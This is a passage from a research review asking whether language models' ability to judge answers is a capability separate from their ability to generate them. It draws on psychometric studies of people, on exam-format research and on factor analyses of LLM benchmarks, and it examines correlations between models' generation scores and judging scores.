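With ten items and the average correlation of 0.098 in Zhu's data, this gives 0.52. The exact value was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. A flawless judge would therefore get almost the same mediocre score, so the value does not measure the judge's reliability.

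KR-20 treats the answers as the test-takers and the checklist points as the items, so a single judge under a single prompt contributes no variation of its own. The statistic mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, changing only that spread moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed fixed. This is range restriction again, among answers instead of language models. Zhu criticises Choi and colleagues on these grounds for treating a model as unfit to judge if a related reliability statistic falls below 0.7.

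The dependability index, another borrowed statistic, can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, but it ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 for the flawless verdicts. Zhu recommends reporting error rates against known answers instead. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its mistakes were lenient. To test whether verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions, researchers have to vary the wording.

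A study of separability also needs a judging test that ranks language models consistently. One way to measure this kind of reliability is to split the test in half, score many models on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation depends on which models are sampled as well as on the test. A set of 500 proofs might reliably separate weak judges from strong ones but still rank the ten best judges almost at random.

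### Differences between models and mechanisms inside them

A factor describes how test-takers differ from one another and doesn't show how any one of them works. Spearman observed that two people's fortunes may rise and fall together because they own shares in the same company. He left the nature of his common function to later research.

A factor analysis could find one ability even if writing and judging used entirely separate circuits inside every language model. If developers always trained both with the same proportion of a growing budget, models with larger budgets would be better at both, and φ would be close to 1. A factor analysis could also find two abilities when both relied on the same knowledge. Two developers might start with the same model, and one might then train it to be agreeable, so that it overlooks errors it could have found. Across many such models, evaluation would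 vary separately from generation.

A φ near 1 would therefore mean that generation scores predict how well a model judges, among models built as they are now. It might still be possible to train one ability without the other. To find out, researchers have to change a model's training in one role and measure the effect on the other.

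## What research on people found about judging and producing

Psychologists were looking for a separate ability to judge long before language models existed. One attempt was J. P. Guilford's structure-of-intellect model, which sorted mental abilities by the operation a person performs, the kind of content involved and the form of the result. *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* (Guilford and Hoepfner, 1966) lists five operations, four kinds of content and six forms, which makes 120 possible abilities.

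Two of the operations are kinds of generation. Divergent production means producing many varied answers, such as uses for a brick, and convergent production means producing the single best one. Evaluation means deciding whether something meets a criterion such as correctness or suitability. The other two are cognition, which in this model means understanding, and memory.

### Guilford's tests of evaluation

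Some of the tests come close to setting the same task in two roles. In Word-Group Naming, a test of convergent production, people name the class to which five words belong. In Class Name Selection, a test of evaluation, they choose the best name for a class from a list. For cat, cow, mule and mare, the right choice is "domestic animals", ahead of "farm animals" and "four-legged animals". Other evaluation tests are closer to everyday judgement. One describes a city that plans to repair its streets first and its sewers later, and asks for the two most serious of five possible objections. (Workers would have to dig up the streets again, and sanitation is more important.)

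The boundaries between operations were not always clear. Deciding whether a word is spelled correctly counted as cognition, although it looks like a plain case of evaluation. Choosing which of five objects could serve an unusual purpose counted as convergent production, but an adapted version counted as evaluation because all the objects could serve the purpose and people had to pick the most practical one.

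Nihira (1965), in *A Factor Analysis of the Semantic-Evaluation Abilities*, a thesis written under Guilford, looked for six evaluation factors in verbal material, one for each form in Guilford's model. Nihira gave 22 new or revised tests, along with established tests of other operations, to 474 pupils at two high schools in Los Angeles County. Three of the factors were well supported, two rested on little more than one test each, and one did not appear.

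To measure the missing factor, Nihira had turned tests of production into tests of judgement. For example, instead of writing a clever title for a story, pupils chose the best title from a list. But their scores on this test partly reflected vocabulary, and the other two tests for the factor grouped with tests of a different kind of evaluation. In their list, published the following year, Guilford and Hoepfner nevertheless counted the missing factor as already demonstrated.

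### Rotating towards a theory

The factors that Nihira did find depended on rotation, the step that chooses among the many sets of loadings that fit the data equally well. For the 202 pupils who took every test, Nihira extracted 16 factors and adjusted them by hand 109 times, keeping them uncorrelated. Nihira first tried to spread the variance as evenly as possible among the factors, and later also tried to find factors that made psychological sense.

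Before rotation, the first factor accounted for 54% of the variance that the 16 factors explained, and the second for only 9%. The first looks like a strong general factor, which the rotation then broke up. The procedure also left the researcher many choices, because rotating 16 uncorrelated factors involves 120 adjustable angles, one for each pair.

John Horn and J. R. Knapp examined how much this kind of support is worth in *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model* (1973). Guilford's group was by then using Procrustes rotation, in which the researcher specifies the loadings a theory predicts and a computer rotates the factors to match them as closely as it can. Horn and Knapp used the same method to test theories they had made up at random, and these received about as much support as Guilford's.

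Guilford replied in 1974 by defending the use of theory to guide rotation. His group argued that purely mathematical rules often produce factors with no psychological meaning. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer Horn and Knapp, who had shown that the method would have found evaluation factors whether or not they existed. A factor that a researcher has rotated towards is therefore weak evidence unless it performs clearly better than random targets. Hardy and colleagues applied the same kind of control to language models when they shuffled questions between benchmarks.

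Later research tested the theory more strictly. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) fitted confirmatory models to seven of Guilford's data sets. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. With correlated factors, Guilford's model fitted better than the alternative. The results therefore gave some support to his way of sorting the tests, but not to his claim that the abilities are independent.

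In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 data sets, including many of Guilford's, by a consistent method. He arrived at a hierarchy with general ability at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. The eight include broad retrieval ability, which covers the fluent production of ideas, but they do not include evaluation.

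### Nihira's correlations without rotation

We can still learn something about evaluation from Nihira's data, because correlations corrected for the tests' unreliability don't depend on factor rotation. The table below shows the published correlations for the 202 pupils after Spearman's correction. It includes the two leading tests for each of the three well-supported evaluation factors, and two scores for understanding material of the same form.

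| | Understanding single ideas | Understanding classes | Understanding relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging single ideas | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Judging classes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Judging relations | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

Judging relations, such as which word best completes an analogy, is indistinguishable here from understanding them. Most of the other correlations are well below 1, so the tests did not all measure a single ability. But if evaluation were a separate ability, the three kinds of judging should correlate more strongly with one another than with understanding material of a different form. Instead, the three correlations between kinds of judging average 0.69, and the six between judging and understanding across different forms average 0.73. With 202 pupils that difference means little, but there is no sign of a shared ability to evaluate.

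The sample probably makes the abilities look more distinct than they are, because its range of IQs was likely restricted. Nihira kept only pupils with IQs of at least 95, since some of the instructions were hard to follow. The standard deviation of their language IQ was 9 points, compared with about 15 in the general population.

A bigger limitation is that the study was designed mainly to separate judging from understanding and included few tests of production. Even so, scores on those few tests followed a different pattern from the rest. On the second factor before rotation, the same nine scores were grouped at one end in both schools. Eight came from tests in which pupils wrote down their own ideas, such as problems with a common object or jobs that an emblem might represent. Writing by hand doesn't explain the pattern, because a test that asked for written definitions of words was not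 in the group.

The research on people, including Carroll's result, gives better support to a separate ability to produce many ideas than to a separate ability to judge them. But producing many ideas is more about quantity than quality, and it is quite different from writing a correct proof.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Research on exam formats offers a more direct comparison, because pupils can answer the same question either by writing an answer or by choosing one. In *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (2003), Michael Rodriguez collected 56 correlations between the two formats from 29 studies. After correction for unreliability, the average correlation was close to 1 when both formats used the same question. It was significantly lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written answers were essays. Much of the apparent effect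 of format therefore comes from differences between the questions.

Traub and Fisher's *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) was one of the more careful experiments. They put two sets of mathematical problems and two sets of verbal questions into three formats, one written and two multiple-choice, and gave all 12 tests to 199 eighth-grade pupils. A confirmatory factor analysis showed little sign that format mattered in mathematics, and weak evidence that the written verbal questions measured something different from the multiple-choice versions.

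Unreliable marking can hide how similar the abilities measured by multiple-choice and written questions are. In studies of the American Advanced Placement exams in the 1990s, Howard Wainer, David Thissen and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores correlated more strongly with written-answer scores than written-answer scores did with one another. This makes sense if both formats measure much the same ability and the written part measures it less reliably, but it would be odd if they measured different abilities.

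Larger surveys gave similar results. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) compared multiple-choice questions with written answers in two international school assessments, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. In both assessments, scores from each format correlated at about 0.5 with pupils' school grades, and the correlations for the two formats differed by no more than 0.02. Multiple-choice questions measured average readers more precisely, while written answers were more precise for weak and strong readers. Two tests can predict grades equally well without measuring the same thing, so this is weaker evidence than a corrected correlation between the formats.

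Choosing among options is only partly like judging a finished answer, so results from multiple-choice tests don't establish that judging and producing are nearly the same ability in people. Pupils can often produce the answer themselves and then look for it in the list. When asked which of 3, 5, 7 and 9 satisfies x³ + x = 130, they can instead test each number, but this checks only an answer, not an argument.

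Multiple-choice questions also guarantee that one option is right. Pupils can find it by eliminating the others, and they must choose exactly one, however strict or lenient they are. An LLM judge that sees a single answer has no guarantee that it is right, and may accept or reject too readily. The research on formats therefore provides evidence mainly about recognising a correct result, and little about finding a flaw in someone else's reasoning.

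### Judging one's own answers

Psychologists have found better evidence of a distinct judging skill by studying metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. In a typical experiment, people answer a question and then rate how confident they are. Someone with good metacognitive sensitivity is more confident when right than when wrong. Sensitivity is separate from metacognitive bias, the tendency to report high or low confidence overall.

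Raw sensitivity depends on how well people do the task itself. Somebody who is mostly guessing has little basis for being more confident in one answer than another. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, therefore used a measure called metacognitive efficiency:

efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

Here d′ measures how well a person tells the two possible answers apart in the task. Meta-d′ is estimated from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that would produce the observed pattern of confidence if the ratings reflected all the information behind the answers, with no added noise. Suppose one person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, and another has 1 for both. The first person's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better in absolute terms, but the second person makes better use of the available information, with an efficiency of 1 against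 the first person's 0.7.

Mazancieux and colleagues gave 181 young adults in Grenoble four tasks of 40 questions each. Participants remembered pairs of words, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and sorted and added up short strings of letters and numbers (7A5N2 becomes 14AN). Every question had two options, because earlier studies often compared tasks with different formats. Those studies mostly found no correlation between metacognitive skill in different tasks, but they had only 23 to 52 participants.

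People's performance was only weakly correlated across the four tasks. Correlations in efficiency were higher, between 0.28 and 0.69, and the 95% interval excluded zero for five of the six pairs of tasks. The difference was clearest between general knowledge and comparing dots, where the correlation was −0.08 for performance and 0.69 for efficiency. People who knew more were no better at comparing dots, but those who were good at judging whether their general-knowledge answers were right also tended to be good at judging whether their dot comparisons were right.

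These figures depend heavily on the statistical method. Forty questions give a noisy estimate of each person's efficiency, so the researchers used a hierarchical model, which analyses everyone together and accounts for the uncertainty in each score. They had planned a different analysis before collecting the data. When they estimated each person separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two remained significant. In their simulations, the hierarchical model recovered the true correlations better than separate estimates did with 40 questions per task, but not with 400. The shared skill is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even the correlation of 0.69 has an interval from 0.36 to 0.94.

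Other studies found similar results with different tasks and measures. In *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence*, metacognitive ability correlated at 0.37 between a memory task and a task in which people learned from changing rewards. Its correlations with performance on those tasks were close to zero, at −0.03 and 0.06. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* studied two kinds of choice with no objectively correct answer, and found that metacognitive ability correlated at 0.58 between choices about risky lotteries and choices between money now and money later.

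The near-zero correlations with performance are partly expected, because measures like these are designed to remove its influence. *Skill and self-knowledge* measured sensitivity both before and after that adjustment to test a popular explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. The explanation is that judging one's work takes the same skill as doing it, so unskilled people also lack the skill to notice their mistakes. Raw sensitivity closely followed performance, but efficiency, the adjusted measure, was unrelated to it. Poor performers had less information to base their confidence on, but were no worse at using it.

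### What carries over to language models

Of this research, the work on metacognition comes closest to meeting the definition of separability, since people seem to differ in metacognitive efficiency in ways that persist across tasks and that performance doesn't explain. A comparable analysis of language models would test whether those that judge well relative to how well they generate in mathematics also do so in programming. It could avoid one weakness of the human studies, because a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring.

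The finding itself transfers less easily, because it concerns people's confidence in their own answers. People can draw on signs such as how quickly an answer came to mind, which a judge of someone else's work doesn't have. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the shared skill may partly be the ability to tell how difficult a question is. A language model with this skill could report low confidence on hard questions and high confidence on easy ones without checking a single answer. That would help it decide when to ask for help, but not which of two answers to the same question is better.

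The close match between choosing and writing in exams may not hold for language models either. Pupils usually learn to solve a kind of problem and recognise its solution in the same lessons. But a developer can train a model on many verdicts without comparable practice in producing answers, or the reverse, which could make the model better at one than the other. However, language models differ far more in overall capability than Nihira's pupils did, which should make their scores in the two roles match more closely.

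The exam research also suggests caution in treating the many multiple-choice benchmarks for language models as tests of judging. A model can often solve the question before choosing an answer, so a high score is better treated as a sign of general capability than as evidence of how well the model would judge another model's work.

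## The general factor in language model benchmarks

Asking whether evaluation is separate from general capability assumes that language models have a general capability. Factor studies since 2023 have mostly found that they do, because models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on the others. The studies disagree about how much of the variation in scores a general factor explains, what causes it, and how many smaller factors there are. A limitation they share is that hardly any of their benchmarks require a model to judge an answer.

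### How strong the general factor is

The earliest of these studies seemed to be evidence against a general factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). These accounted for 82% of the variance, but the fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which is unsurprising with almost as many tasks as models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

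Three factors don't rule out a strong general one. The 27 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and the first principal component of K tests with an average correlation of r̄ must explain at least this share of their variance:

(1 + (K − 1)r̄) / K

For these tasks, the formula gives about 58%. A rotated three-factor solution does not show this figure because rotation divides the common variance among the factors.

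In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked directly for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of human ability. The researchers had expected four narrower abilities under a general one, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model also fitted badly. They settled on a bifactor model, in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance and a weaker factor covered the knowledge and reading tests. Its good fit (CFI of 0.984) partly reflects adjustments made after seeing the data, such as allowing three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained.

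Their table of correlations also shows why it is risky to infer two abilities from one low correlation. The lowest value, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, one chosen to measure reasoning and the other to measure learned mathematics. Correcting for the published reliabilities raises it only to 0.44. The two sets may measure different things, but each has at most about 50 questions, and the choice of questions may affect the correlation as much as the abilities do. A similar correlation between one judging test and one generation test would be equally hard to interpret.

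The general factor also appears on much harder benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, which included tests of programming, competition mathematics, long documents and multi-step computer tasks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported no others. The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, down to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult expert questions. Squaring the loadings shows that the general factor left 11% of the variance unexplained on GPQA Diamond and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam. Other abilities could explain some of that variance, particularly since parallel analysis can miss a factor that few tests measure.

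Estimates from principal component analysis vary more widely. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the entries were missing. On the five main benchmarks, for which 19 models had complete scores, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks and found that the first component explained only about half of the variance.

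The difference probably comes more from the data than from the models' abilities. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and the 19 models range from Llama 2 to early reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's data include video questions, games and computer-aided design. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. Any percentage describing how general language models' capabilities are therefore depends on which tests and models a study includes.

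### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance among models released up to February 2023, 92% over the following year, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% after that. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, particularly since reasoning models arrived. If so, evaluation could vary more independently in current models than in older ones.

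The evidence for a decline is weak. The last period contains only four models, and if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. Models released within a few months of one another also tend to be similar in ability, and this narrower range would weaken the correlations even if nothing else had changed. When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%.

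Removing the first component from a set of benchmark scores can itself make the remaining correlations negative, which could easily mislead a study of evaluation. Krakauer removed it from the five main benchmarks, found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and took this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But if five benchmarks have about equal weight in the first component, removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is close to the observed average of −0.24.

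The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond, the two hardest benchmarks, correlated at 0.59, and those for grade-school mathematics and programming correlated at 0.53. With only 19 models, this is weak evidence of two narrower abilities. Because the same arithmetic applies to generation and judging benchmarks, removing their first component would produce negative correlations between the two roles, which a researcher might mistake for a trade-off.

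### Benchmarks that come close to evaluation

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the largest number of factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, they tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they gave names such as "Domain QA" and "Grad-level reasoning". The same eight factors re-emerged when they left out a random 30% of the models, so the factors are not simply noise.

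They also aren't evidence against a general factor, because the researchers used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated and tends to split a general factor into several. The resulting scores can be odd. For example, Pythia-Chat-7B, a small open model, was among the leaders on graduate-level reasoning. Maimon and colleagues also compared 13 models' scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. The average of the eight skill scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86.

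Maimon and colleagues found that tasks that ask a model to classify a text mostly fell on different factors from tasks that ask it to write something. Separate abilities to judge and to produce would create roughly this pattern, but the scoring could explain it more simply. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the written answers, while fixed formulas scored most of the classification tasks. If DeepSeek-R1 gives higher marks to a certain style, models that write in that style would gain on all the written tasks, which would produce a factor unrelated to the difference between classifying and writing.

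Classifying a text also differs from judging an answer. QNLI is the task in this battery closest to evaluation. In it, a model decides whether a given sentence contains the answer to a given question. QNLI loaded at 0.92 on a factor it shared with tests of logical entailment, social bias and grammar. No other task in the battery requires a model to judge whether an answer is right, so this factor provides little evidence about judging.

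The other batteries have even less to offer.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result | Closest thing to an evaluation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance | Classifying comments as toxic |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 65.6% | None, though most tests are multiple-choice |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight uncorrelated factors | Deciding whether a sentence answers a question |
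| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% | None |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | First component, about half | None among the benchmarks listed |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | General factor plus one factor per benchmark | Deciding whether short arguments are valid |

The task in the last row is one small part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. It does test verification, but a single task cannot define a factor, because an ability that only one task measures cannot be distinguished from the quirks of that task's questions.

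These studies show that the ability to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks is largely general, but not whether the ability to judge answers belongs with it. That is plausible, since tests as different as competition mathematics and customer service load on the same factor. However, judging requires finding what is wrong with somebody else's work, which none of these benchmarks tests.

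Haznitrama and colleagues made one small comparison between choosing an answer and writing one. They gave ten models 200 puzzles made of letters, digits and symbols. Each puzzle required the model to work out the rules of a three-by-three grid and supply the missing cell. The models chose from eight options in one version and wrote their own answers in the other. GPT-5 scored 54% when choosing and 60.5% when writing, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast from 69% to 55.5%. People scored about the same in both versions.

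Separability requires differences in opposite directions, but this comparison has a confound. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on these puzzles because both had been using up their output limits. In a separate comparison, switching it off improved models' scores when they chose from options but had no consistent effect when they wrote their own answers. The contrast between these models may therefore reflect their settings more than their abilities.

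### What could produce a general factor

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and take separate work to improve, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

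A third possibility is that scale is the common cause. Larger models trained on more data do better at most tasks, even if the skills involved have little else in common.

Psychologists have known of a fourth explanation since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise solely because tests draw on overlapping skills. Suppose there are thousands of small, independent and equally important skills, and each test uses a random 70% of them. Any two tests then share many skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.7. This is close to the average Ilić and Gignac found, even though the example includes no general ability. Krakauer accordingly distinguishes the general factor, which is a statistical regularity, from a general ability that causes the correlations. The correlations establish only the statistical regularity.

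The explanations have different consequences for evaluation. If one underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, judging should improve along with it, and a developer would gain little from training a model specifically to judge. If developers are improving many independent abilities at once, judging will keep pace with the others only while somebody works on it. If scale is the cause, larger models should be better judges, but among models of the same size, those that write better answers need not be better judges. If overlap is the cause, how closely judging improves with writing depends on how many skills the two share. Many probably are shared, such as understanding the question and knowing the subject.

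Some evidence favours the contingent view. Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, with high weights for multi-step computer tasks and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst could not interpret this component until a colleague pointed out that it corresponded to Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five highest-scoring models on it were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

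Epoch AI calls this only "a bit of evidence", which seems right. The five Claude models are successive products of one company, so they count as far fewer than five independent observations. But the example shows that one company's priorities can produce a factor. A factor for evaluation could arise the same way, and might disappear once rival companies adopted the same priorities.

Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). These are only correlations across 29 models, but the negative one is easy to explain, because such training rewards useful replies over accurate prediction of ordinary text.

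Release dates offer a partial test of whether the general factor only reflects newer models being better at everything. Krakauer found that a linear time trend accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five main benchmarks. After removing the trend, the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance, compared with 90% before. Time therefore explains only part of the general factor. But this doesn't rule out the contingent view, because at any given time some companies can afford to improve everything more than others.

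### Separating scale from capability

Estimates of how closely the general factor follows model size differ considerably. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Size alone cannot account for a factor this strong, because two tests with the study's average loading of 0.81 would correlate at 0.66, and controlling for size would lower this only to about 0.57. However, the gains from size were steepest below 10 billion parameters, so a linear correlation somewhat understates its influence.

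Burnell and colleagues found that model size was related to all three of their factors, but more strongly to comprehension (0.70) than to reasoning (0.51) or language modelling (0.49). Maimon and colleagues report a noticeable correlation with size for only one of their eight factors. Their test is weak because their open models had no more than 27 billion parameters, and most of the other models came from companies that had not disclosed their size.

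In contrast, Kearns argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor models of language models is largely a stand-in for size. Such models include test scores and unobserved abilities but leave out size, so the strongest factor tends to absorb its influence. Scaling laws, which predict performance from size, have the opposite fault of ignoring measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches so that size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores. In simplified form:

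f = β log N + u

x = Λf + ε

Here N is the number of parameters, β is the effect of size on each capability, and u is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. The second line is the ordinary factor model. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly open models, the model that includes size fitted better than ordinary factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws.

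If generation and evaluation are two of these capabilities, the correlation between their values of u is the relationship among models of equal size, and it can be much weaker than the overall one. Suppose the two capabilities correlate at 0.85 overall, and each correlates at 0.8 with log N. The correlation between the two values of u is then

(0.85 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.58

Across all models, 28% of the variance in evaluation is separate from generation. Among models of equal size, the figure is 66%.

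Hardy and colleagues separate size from capability in another way. They estimated how steeply scores rise with size, and how much that slope varies with the benchmark, the model's architecture, the person or group who submitted it, and how it was prepared for use. They summarise the result as a reliability:

β² / (β² + variance of the slopes)

The reliability was 0.97 for the general factor but only 0.53 for raw benchmark scores, where the variation in slopes was almost as large as the average slope. Size therefore has a steady benefit for general capability, but its benefit on any particular benchmark is hard to predict. This agrees with Kearns that size and the general factor are closely connected. But size may not be the whole explanation, since Hardy and colleagues link only about 40% of the variation in scores to it.

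They also found that scaling can improve scores on one benchmark while scores on another fall. Similarly, larger models might score higher on a judging benchmark because they know more, while the part of the score specific to judging stayed the same or declined. A chart of raw scores against model size would show only the combined result.

The submitter of a model accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Hardy and colleagues caution that this category combines training methods, documentation and other things they could not observe. Still, the result is consistent with differences between developers having a separate effect on scores. A study of evaluation would have to rule out those differences as the source of any judging factor.

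### A template for testing evaluation

Factor analysis can find more than one factor when the tests differ enough. For example, an analysis of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks found three factors, so safety is evidently not a single quality.

Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which people work out which picture completes a pattern, give another example. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on these puzzles. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% and GPT-5 only 28%, although GPT-5 was stronger on most benchmarks. Across the models, scores on the matrices correlated at only 0.09 with average performance on standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns. These figures are tentative because the study covered only ten models, and only six of them had ARC-AGI 2 scores. If the result holds, a battery with several tests of this kind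 could contain a second factor that the usual benchmarks would not reveal.

Research on creativity comes closer to the study that evaluation needs. In one analysis, a creativity factor remained after researchers removed the influence of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A study of evaluation could do the same by giving many models several judging tests, removing the influence of general capability, and checking whether the remaining scores still correlate. It would need at least two judging tests, and preferably more, because the remaining scores from a single test would have nothing to correlate with.

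What the result shows depends on how much the control removes, and fluid reasoning is only part of a model's general capability. Models also differ in how much they know, how well they write and how faithfully they follow instructions, which could all raise scores on several creativity tests at once. A factor that remains after controlling for fluid reasoning is distinct from fluid reasoning, but it may still be part of the general factor. The risk of mistaking general capability for a separate ability is greater for evaluation, because checking a proof or a factual claim depends heavily on knowledge of the subject.

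Even a control for the right ability can fail if it measures that ability imperfectly. Suppose that judging depends only on general capability, and that two judging tests each load on it at 0.9, so that they correlate at 0.81. Controlling for general capability itself would reduce this correlation to zero, but researchers can only control for a measurement of it. The table shows the correlation that would remain with different controls. The loadings for the two single benchmarks are those published by Haznitrama and colleagues.

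| Control for general capability | Loading | Correlation left between the two judging tests |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Average of ten benchmarks that each load at 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| General factor, measured without error | 1 | 0 |

Every correlation above zero would look like evidence of a separate ability to judge, although there is no such ability in this example. With 156 models, even the smallest would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A larger sample would only make these spurious correlations look more certain.

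A stronger test would estimate the general factor and the judging factor together in one statistical model that allows for measurement error in every benchmark. The general factor should come from a broad set of generation tasks, including tasks in the subjects that the judges assess. If the judging factor helped to predict scores on new judging tests, and still appeared when researchers compared language models of similar size and left out one developer at a time, the evidence that evaluation is separable would be stronger than the evidence for any ability in the studies above.

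## Do models that generate better also judge better?

Since 2025, several studies have scored the same language models as both generators and judges. When the models differ widely in ability, the better generators are usually the better judges, with correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.97. Some study designs inflate these figures, and the link is much harder to see among models of similar strength.

### One model as the standard for both roles

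*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) found the highest correlation between generation and evaluation. The researchers ranked 15 models as generators and as judges on two collections of user requests. AlpacaEval has 805 mostly open-ended requests, and Arena-Hard has 500 harder and more technical ones. A model's generation score was its win rate against an older version of GPT-4, with GPT-4o picking the better reply in each pair. Its evaluation score was how often it agreed with GPT-4o when it judged such pairs itself.

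They expressed this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of pairs on which the two judges agree, and c is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. If a model agrees with GPT-4o on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, its kappa is 0.6.

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which uses each model's rank instead of its score, was 0.84 on AlpacaEval, 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.94 on WildBench.

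These results depend on how Liu and colleagues filtered the judging test. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and they discarded both versions of the pair whenever its two judgments disagreed. This removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval test and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard test. Without the filter, the correlations fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

Without filtering, the AlpacaEval test partly rewards judges for sharing GPT-4o's bias toward a reply's position. If GPT-4o picks whichever reply comes first, the answer key lists reply A as correct in one order and reply B in the other. A judge that prefers A both times gets one right and one wrong, while a judge with GPT-4o's bias gets both right. A judge that ignores the order could match the unfiltered key on at most 71% of items. But the filter also removes many close calls, which a judge has to decide in practice. The correlation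 of 0.97 therefore applies only to the half of the comparisons on which GPT-4o chose the same reply in both orders.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o's judgments were the standard for both generation and evaluation. A model with similar preferences, perhaps for long, neatly formatted replies, scores higher on both without being better at either.

Liu and colleagues' own results show signs of this. They turned the filtered Arena-Hard pairs into a benchmark called AlignEval, with one answer key from GPT-4o and another from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tested 23 models on it. When the key changed from GPT-4o's to Claude's, an earlier version of GPT-4o fell from second to a tie for seventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from tenth to first.

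*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) suggests that the problem is widespread. Across the 56 benchmarks it compared, whether two benchmarks used the same LLM judge predicted the similarity of their results better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept.

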